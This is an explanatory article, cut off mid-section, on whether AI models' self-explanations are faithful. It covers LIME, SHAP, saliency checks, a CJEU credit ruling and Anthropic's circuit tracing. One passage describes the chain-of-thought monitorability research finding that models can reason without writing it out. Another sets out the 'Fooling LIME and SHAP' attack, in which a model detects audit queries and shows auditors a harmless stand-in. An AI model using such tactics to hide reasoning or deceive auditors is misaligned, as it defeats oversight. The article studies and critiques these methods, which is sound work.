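# Can AI models explain how they reached an answer? Self-explanation as a test of understanding and a ground for trust

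## What counts as explaining how an answer was reached

A self-explanation is an AI model's own account, in words, of why or how it gave an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce these accounts on request. A user who receives a diagnosis or a tax calculation can ask "why?" and get a fluent paragraph back. That paragraph may not describe what happened inside the model, which matters because people use such explanations to decide how far to trust the answer.

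Some older AI programs reached their answers in ways that were easy to trace. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, applied rules its programmers had written by hand. When a doctor wanted a reason, the program could list the rules that had contributed to the diagnosis. A language model isn't built from hand-written rules. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and no engineer chooses what any particular number does. This is why these systems are often called "black boxes". Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application produces a certain output for a given input.

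### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the question into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A three-paragraph reply takes several hundred rounds.

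Suppose a model is asked how many letters are in the surname of the author of *Hamlet*. To answer 11, it would ordinarily have to identify Shakespeare and then work out the number of letters in his name. It can do this in writing, by putting down the name and counting through it. Or the activations in an early layer may represent Shakespeare, and later layers may turn that into a number. The first token the model outputs is then the answer, and a reader sees no steps.

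A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting, and found that models did better on arithmetic and other multi-step problems when they wrote one. Developers now also train some models, called reasoning models, to write at length before they answer. In the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning text can take any form that helps the model reach a rewarded answer.

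To solve hard enough problems, a model has to write out some of its intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. The number of layers is fixed, so a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text at some point. The paper adds that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human language and tend to keep using words in the usual way.

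A model must write out some of its reasoning on a hard problem, but it may leave out other reasoning that mattered just as much. If it can solve a problem in a single pass through its layers, it need not write out any reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues also warned that new designs might let models do long reasoning in their activations instead of in text.

Researchers can roughly measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 leading models artificial reasoning tasks along with filler, which are tokens that don't look like reasoning and have no bearing on the problem but give the model more positions at which to compute. Many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, works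 out elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. That evidence is indirect, because outsiders can't see the raw reasoning text of closed models, but it fits with findings from government testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Where an explanation can come from

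One place to look for an explanation of the answer 11 is the chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the order of events in symbols. Given a question x, the model first produces reasoning r and then an answer y:

r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

In the second expression, the model draws the answer from a probability distribution conditioned on both the question and the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but it may not have done so. A model could have answered 11 even without writing out the count.

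If the user asks for reasons afterwards, the order reverses. The model produces the answer first, and then an explanation z:

y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

This is a post-hoc explanation, and it cannot have influenced an answer that already existed. It could also be written from the question and answer alone. A schoolteacher who saw the question and the number 11 could write an excellent explanation while knowing nothing about the model.

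Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and that an explanation is simply more output from the same machinery. This is probably too strong as a claim about the design. When a transformer explains an answer, it can still draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, including those where it was working out the answer. Whether it uses them to describe itself has to be tested by experiment, and some of the evidence is encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by other models that had behaved the same way on the question. The models' own explanations were consistently better guides to their behaviour, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. This is hard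 to reconcile with the idea that a model explaining itself is in the same position as the schoolteacher.

An explanation can also come from a researcher who studies the model without relying on its own account. Some methods involve changing the input and observing how the output shifts, without examining the model's internals. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal computations that cause the behaviour. For the *Hamlet* question, that would mean finding the activations that represent Shakespeare, altering them, and seeing whether the number changes. Activations are hard to interpret because they are long lists of unlabelled numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares them to neural activity in the brain and says that earlier tools for studying them gave results only trained researchers could interpret. Sun adds that an explanation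 that matches a few internal signals may capture only part of the computation.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to stop conflating two terms that earlier researchers had used for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

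A model asked how many letters are in "Shakespeare" might answer 11 and then explain that it counted them. Perhaps it did, but language models take in tokens, not letters, and it may have recalled the number from a piece of trivia in its training text. In that case, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Everything it says about the name is true, and counting is a good way to reach 11, but the model didn't reach the answer that way.

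Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a model drops the second "a", gets 10, and then describes exactly that faulty count, its explanation is faithful even though its answer is wrong. A faithful explanation is more useful than an unfaithful one to anyone looking for errors.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that a system can be built to give plausible explanations by attaching a text generator to a model and training it on explanations written by people. The generator will learn to produce what people find reasonable, but nothing in that training ties its output to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the defence would spend its time contesting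 a reason that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people rate explanations for faithfulness, however careful the raters are, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, even when they are labelled as ratings of faithfulness.

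They also reject a subtler test, whether people make better decisions when they have the explanations. Their counterexample is a made-up system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they trust the outputs with the nicer-looking highlights. Yet the explanations are all false, since the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

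An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so it will misdescribe what the model does on some inputs, and no one should expect it to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is too easy to find one such input and declare a whole method unfaithful. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

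### Testing without an answer key

An examiner can check a model's sum against the correct total, but can't check its explanation of how it got there in the same way, because nobody can read the true process directly. This is still a problem when researchers look inside the model. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Every test of whether an explanation is faithful therefore measures something else that should accompany faithfulness.

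Many tests are behavioural. The experimenter adds a word or a hint to the question, finds that the answer changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions the addition. In prediction tests, an observer reads the explanation and tries to predict how the model will answer related questions, on the theory that a true account should help. In intervention tests, the experimenter changes whatever the explanation names as important, either in the text or inside the model, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. These methods overlap in practice, and each needs an assumption to infer the reasoning process from what was measured.

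The assumptions are shakier for language models than for earlier, simpler systems. A common one is that a model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if it reasons about them similarly. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that the same question can get different answers on different runs. They also describe models that still judge the sentiment of a text after experimenters have removed every word that expresses any. If a model had cited those words as its reason, the test alone could not show whether the explanation was false all along or whether the words did matter and the model guessed once they were gone.

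There is also direct evidence that the tests do not all measure the same thing. Sun and co-workers trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, then applied other measures. The gains did not consistently carry over, even between tests that all work by altering the text. So a statement that a model is faithful, say, 60 per cent of the time means little unless it names the test.

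### Explaining the subject, explaining oneself

A model can explain why 36 + 59 is 95 by describing how to carry the one. To explain how it got 95, it would have to describe its own computation, which may be nothing like the schoolbook method. These are different abilities, though the two explanations can have almost the same wording ("you carry the one", "I carried the one"). Anyone can check the first explanation by doing the sum, but checking the second requires the indirect tests just described.

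For many purposes, users only need an explanation of the subject, not of the model's reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments that a person can weigh, rather than as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. In their medical example, the model lays out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor decides. If the evidence is real and relevant to the case, it hardly matters whether it influenced the model's answer. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with their proposal. One way to reconcile the two is to ask what the user is deciding. A doctor weighing one diagnosis can check the evidence on its merits, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model for its next thousand patients needs to know what drives the model's answers, and a good argument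 about one patient doesn't show that.

Much of the debate over self-explanation concerns three claims about the second ability. One is that models can truthfully report how they reached an answer, an empirical claim that may hold for some models and tasks and fail for others. Another is that general intelligence requires this ability, so a system that cannot account for its own reasoning lacks something essential, however well it performs. The third is that safe deployment requires it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, defends a related claim, that advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability. Scrutability is the broader demand, since an outside researcher might be able to supply an explanation that the model cannot.

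Either claim could be true without the other. Models might report their reasoning well without that being a sign of general intelligence, and a model that reports its reasoning badly might still be safe to use if other checks are good enough. But someone who accepts both requirements and finds that models cannot meet them has to conclude that no present model is generally intelligent and that none should be used.

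## Explaining a refused application after the fact: credit scoring, LIME and SHAP

In credit scoring, the law already requires an explanation. Nobody expects the score itself to include one, so the company that calculated it has to produce the explanation afterwards. Researchers have built general-purpose tools for doing this.

On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on what such an explanation must contain (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

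The agency had already given CK some explanation. It sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was too little for her to understand where the score came from. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that the information also contradicted the profile behind the refusal. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, since it pointed to the opposite of the actual decision.

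### What the Court required

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers had argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. The CJEU held that it does. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, and must do so concisely and in a form she can follow. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and it's often hard to make an explanation both faithful and easy to follow.

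The most faithful explanation the agency could give is the scoring formula itself. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have it, along with the data that went into it, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The right to an explanation exists so that people can contest a decision, which they can't do if they can't follow the reasons. A company must still explain its decision even if its calculations are complicated.

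As an alternative, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation might tell an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, calls this a good method. It gives the applicant information she can use, lets the agency keep its formula secret, and allows a regulator to check the claim by changing the address history and running the model again. But a true counterfactual can leave out other factors that affected the result. The same applicant might also have passed if she had been a man, and an agency free to choose which counterfactual to report is unlikely to report that one.

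Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU decided that a country may not settle the matter in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. This arrangement could also help check whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna expert had wanted the agency to release scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account against them. If she cannot see those records, the authority or court may still be able to make the comparison.

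The CJEU left CK's own dispute for the Austrian courts to decide, but its ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had written to the trade body for financial services about it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a similar right in *Article 86*, whose current wording is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. People can ask for an explanation when a company or public body uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, which is limited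 to fully automated decisions, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a case like CK's would stay under the GDPR.

It's less clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another law firm, Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for everything it doesn't list separately, so on the face of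 the text, Article 86 already applies. However, the postponed rules include those in Section 1 that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that credit-scoring systems don't count as high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply to them before then.

Under an older rule, American lenders who turn someone down must give the principal reasons, usually no more than four, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. A clerk could read the reasons off a simple points-based scorecard, but when a model combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody designed, the lender needs a method for working out which ones mattered for that applicant.

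### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a widely used method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME works by submitting inputs to the scoring model and reading the outputs, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave quite simply for inputs close to a single case.

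To explain one refusal, LIME makes perhaps 5,000 altered copies of the applicant's record and runs each through the scoring model. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real applicant. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a handful of variables, to match the scoring model's results as closely as possible on the copies with the most weight. The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. A large coefficient on income means that income strongly affects the score for people much like this applicant.

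Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the applicant, f is the scoring model and G is the family of simple models to choose from. L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of variables g uses. Without that penalty, the best imitation might be too long for anyone to read. For L they use a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies z:

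L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z′ is a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of the words in a text. D is the distance between the copy and the applicant, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and so how large the neighbourhood is.

LIME can catch serious mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages in a discussion group about atheism from messages in one about Christianity. It was right on 94 per cent of the test messages held back from training, which would persuade many people to use it. LIME showed that in one case the model was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were from the atheism group, so the model had learned a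 coincidence in the training data that would not hold elsewhere.

They also acknowledged that the method can fail. If the scoring model is highly nonlinear even for applicants similar to this one, there may be no weighted sum that explains its decision faithfully. LIME's simplified description of the input can also leave out what matters. LIME usually explains an image classifier by blanking out patches of the picture, which can't reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint.

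### SHAP: dividing the score between the variables

SHAP, the other widely used tool, is based on the game theory problem of how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his method to models, treating the input variables as the players and the prediction as the payout.

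Write F for the set of all variables, and v(S) for the score the model would be expected to give if it knew only the variables in the set S. The contribution of variable i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second is the change from adding i to S.

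Take a model that estimates the risk that an applicant will default, using only income and postcode. Knowing nothing about her, it puts the risk at 0.2, the average for all applicants. Knowing only her income, it says 0.5. Knowing only her postcode, it says 0.3, and knowing both, 0.8. With two variables there are two orderings, so each counts for half:

Income: ½ · (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ · (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4

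Postcode: ½ · (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ · (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2

The two contributions add up to 0.6, the gap between the average risk of 0.2 and her risk of 0.8. Income and postcode together raise the estimate by 0.2 more than the sum of what each does alone, and the Shapley formula splits the extra equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only the Shapley values have all three of these properties. The contributions must sum to the actual prediction. A variable that is missing from the input must have a contribution of zero. And if a model changes so that a variable makes at least as much difference as before, regardless of the other variables, its contribution must not fall. These requirements are sensible for dividing a payout, but contributions that meet them may not answer the question a refused applicant is asking.

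SHAP also has to approximate. Twenty variables give more than a million sets to evaluate, so the software evaluates only a sample. And most models can't accept a blank in place of an income, so someone has to decide what "not knowing her income" means. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other people's records, as though the variables were independent. But income and postcode are related, so this can produce combinations that no real applicant has.

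### What the numbers mean

LIME and SHAP can give different answers about the same decision even when both work as designed. In the example above, LIME could be fitted to the same four scores, with a weight of 1 for the complete record, ½ for each record with one variable removed and ¼ for the empty record. LIME's formula produces these weights for a suitable σ. With no complexity penalty, the best-fitting sum has a coefficient of about 0.43 for income and 0.23 for postcode, where SHAP gave 0.4 and 0.2. A smaller neighbourhood would move the LIME figures towards 0.5 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's usual weighting does not produce Shapley values, so it must break at least one of the requirements that only Shapley values meet in full. In this case, the LIME sum is 0.78 for an applicant whose actual risk estimate is 0.8.

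These differences are small, but when many variables interact, they could change which reason a refusal letter lists first. LIME's explanations can also vary because they depend on random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this, since distant samples are given little weight. A follow-up, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), concluded that the process has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

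It's easy to read too much into these figures. Income contributed 0.4 to the applicant's risk estimate, but if the lender ignored her income, the estimate would fall by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. She also can't tell from the SHAP value whether a higher income would help. If income is a model's only variable, her SHAP value is just her own risk estimate minus the average. Two such models could agree on both numbers, and so give her the same explanation, yet call for opposite advice because a rise in income from its present level would lower her estimated risk in one and raise it in the other.

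Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) generalized this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and whose explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both meet these conditions. They proved that, for any moderately rich class of models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in a variable, or at detecting whether the model relies on that variable at all near the input.

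This result concerns what can happen, so SHAP may still be informative about the fairly smooth models that lenders often train. But users can't tell from the SHAP values alone whether their model is one of these. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For a refused applicant, that would mean changing the income and looking at the new decision, which is close to what the CJEU suggested. Researchers use a similar method to test the reasons language models give for their own answers.

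### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP both learn about a model by feeding it altered records, and a dishonest lender can exploit this. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let customers and regulators test it first. The altered records don't look much like real ones, because adding random noise to every variable, or filling gaps with other people's data, produces unlikely combinations. So Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones and used it to switch between two models:

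e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if it doesn't

The model f discriminates, and ψ is harmless. Real applicants mostly get f, while the explanation tools mostly see ψ.

For the experiments, the researchers made f as biased as possible by basing its decisions on race or gender alone. It used race on two American datasets, one of 6,172 criminal defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and one of 1,994 communities and their crime rates. It used gender on German records of 1,000 loan applicants. On the German data, ψ used the loan rate as a percentage of income, and on the American data it used an invented variable unrelated to race. The researchers then counted how often the explanation tool ranked the harmless variable first instead of race or gender.

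| Dataset | Basis of the real decisions | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column matters because a disguised model is of little use if it stops making the decisions the lender wants. The version that fooled LIME matched f on every held-out record. The version for SHAP did not always match, because its detector sometimes mistook real records for altered ones. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the invented variable took its place with a coefficient of 0.42.

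SHAP was harder to fool when ψ used two invented variables. The attack then pushed race out of first place for only 67 per cent of the COMPAS defendants and 71 per cent of the communities. Slack and colleagues put this down to the rule that SHAP contributions have to add up, which tends to spread them over several variables. A model that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a lender would also have to guess which tool the regulator would use. Researchers were still working on defences when *SHLIME* (2025) proposed one.

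These were extreme, rigged models, so the results don't show how often LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary ones. But ordinary models share the weakness that the attack exploits. Training does not specifically teach a model to produce sensible outputs for records unlike any real person's, and LIME and SHAP base their explanations largely on those outputs. An auditor could probably catch this lender with a much simpler check, by changing only the gender in real German loan records and seeing whether the decisions flipped. A record with one plausible change still looks real, so the discriminatory model would usually make the decision.

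### Explanations that survive the destruction of the model

An explanation tool can also mislead people without any fraud if its output depends too little on the model. The best-known demonstration involves saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for an image recognition model's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several tools that produce these maps by deliberately breaking the model and checking whether the map changed.

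The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change with a tiny change in each pixel. A variant called Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for a trained image recogniser's response to a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that described what the model had learned should have changed substantially by then. The gradient map did change, as did the map from another method, GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, kept producing the same picture however much of the network they randomised.

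They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. By memorising the training set, such a network can label more than 95 per cent of it correctly, as theirs did, but it does no better than chance on new images. Given a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues argued that if an explanation stayed the same after someone had assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

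They traced the problem to edges. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that finds outlines without using a trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird highlighted naturally concludes that the model recognised the bird. For some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, visual inspection and statistics gave different results. The bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when they took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed.

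*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result, finding that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, for example a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the object each model was trained to name, produced maps that looked different from those of a random network, and did as well as the plain gradient. One likely reason for the earlier failure is that in a picture of a single object on a plain background, any tool that finds outlines will seem to have found what the model used.

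So failing the original test is weaker evidence against a tool than it first appeared, and passing it is weak evidence in the tool's favour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test on a new method, but only as a complementary diagnostic, because the test has known shortcomings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* acknowledges that saliency maps also have no known correct answer to be compared with.

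### Rudin's case for doing without explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that much of this effort is a mistake, and that where a decision can seriously harm someone, people should use a model they can understand from the start. Slack and colleagues summarise the criticism by saying that after-the-fact explanations may not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations instead of the original computation.

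Rudin's central argument is that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model, which the lender could use instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some applicants. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong one time in ten, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of the errors. Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output correctly might use different variables, and so misrepresent how the model produced that output.

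Rudin argues that on structured data with meaningful variables, such as criminal records or loan applications, careful work usually finds an interpretable model about as accurate as a black box, though many people expect simple models to be less accurate. The main example is three rules that predict rearrest using only age, sex and the number of prior offences, with accuracy similar to that of COMPAS. A defendant could read the rules in a few seconds and check whether the court had applied them correctly. Rudin therefore concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision where an interpretable model performs equally well.

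For credit scoring this seems to me a strong argument, though it doesn't remove every difficulty.

The rules above use sex openly, and a lender's readable formula could still use postcode as a stand-in for race. But a regulator can see the variable in the model itself, without relying on a tool like LIME to reveal it. An interpretable model also makes the CJEU's demands easier to meet, since the lender can describe the procedure it "actually applied" in a form short enough to read.

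Language models, by contrast, have no interpretable substitute. Three rules can predict rearrest about as well as a commercial product, but no readable set of rules can summarise a medical file or answer an arbitrary question about tax. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns structured data and does not imply that a readable program could do these jobs. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly said they built LIME to work on any model because many of the best classifiers in 2016 already could not be interpreted directly. A lender can still follow Rudin's advice by not letting a language model decide on loans, but anyone with a task that only a language model can do has to accept a black box or leave the task undone.

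LIME and SHAP are of limited help in explaining a language model's reply. Either tool can estimate which words in a question made a particular next word more likely, but a reply contains hundreds of words, and a ranking of input words leaves out the steps in between. If a model adds two numbers, the ranking will show that both numbers mattered but not how the model combined them. To find that out, researchers have to examine the computation inside the model, which they can then compare with the model's own explanation.

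## How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

In March 2025 Anthropic published a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation of a sum with the computation behind it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. It uses circuit tracing, a technique that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes.

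### Building a readable copy of the model

Much of the processing in each layer of a language model happens in units called neurons. These are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of each layer's neurons using different units, called features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that often stands for a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The training penalised errors and having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for mainly by reading the passages that activate it most.

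Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. At every layer, they add back the difference between its output and the original's as an "error" term that nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may get there in a different way.

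The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features drove which. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them on this prompt. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each earlier feature contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software prunes the graph to the parts that most affect the output, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

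At this point they have only a hypothesis about the copy. To test it in the original model, they suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before running these tests.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed both routes. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

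Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, they found California features by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and when they switched these on and suppressed the Texas features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

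*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses this experiment as a benchmark for checking explanations, because it could have refuted the explanation. The features come from the copy, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the production model. If the copy had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would probably have failed. Šekrst and Geld add that the test reduces the problem of relying on a copy but doesn't remove it, since the researchers can only manipulate the features they find in the copy.

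The result also holds outside Anthropic. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using software for the grouping and labelling. Switching off the group that the software labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

### Two routes to 95

The researchers ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that responds to a total of about 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 shows up as a regular grid of dots.

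In the graph for 36 + 59, one path deals with rough size. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. Another path deals only with last digits. It detects a 6 and a 9, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither result is enough by itself, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The full graph has a further path of middling precision.)

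The feature that pairs a final 6 with a final 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of digits that sums to 5, directly from the digits. Writing h for its total input above the threshold,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

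because the same four digits contribute to both sides. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. The model gets around this by first recognising particular pairs and then combining them.

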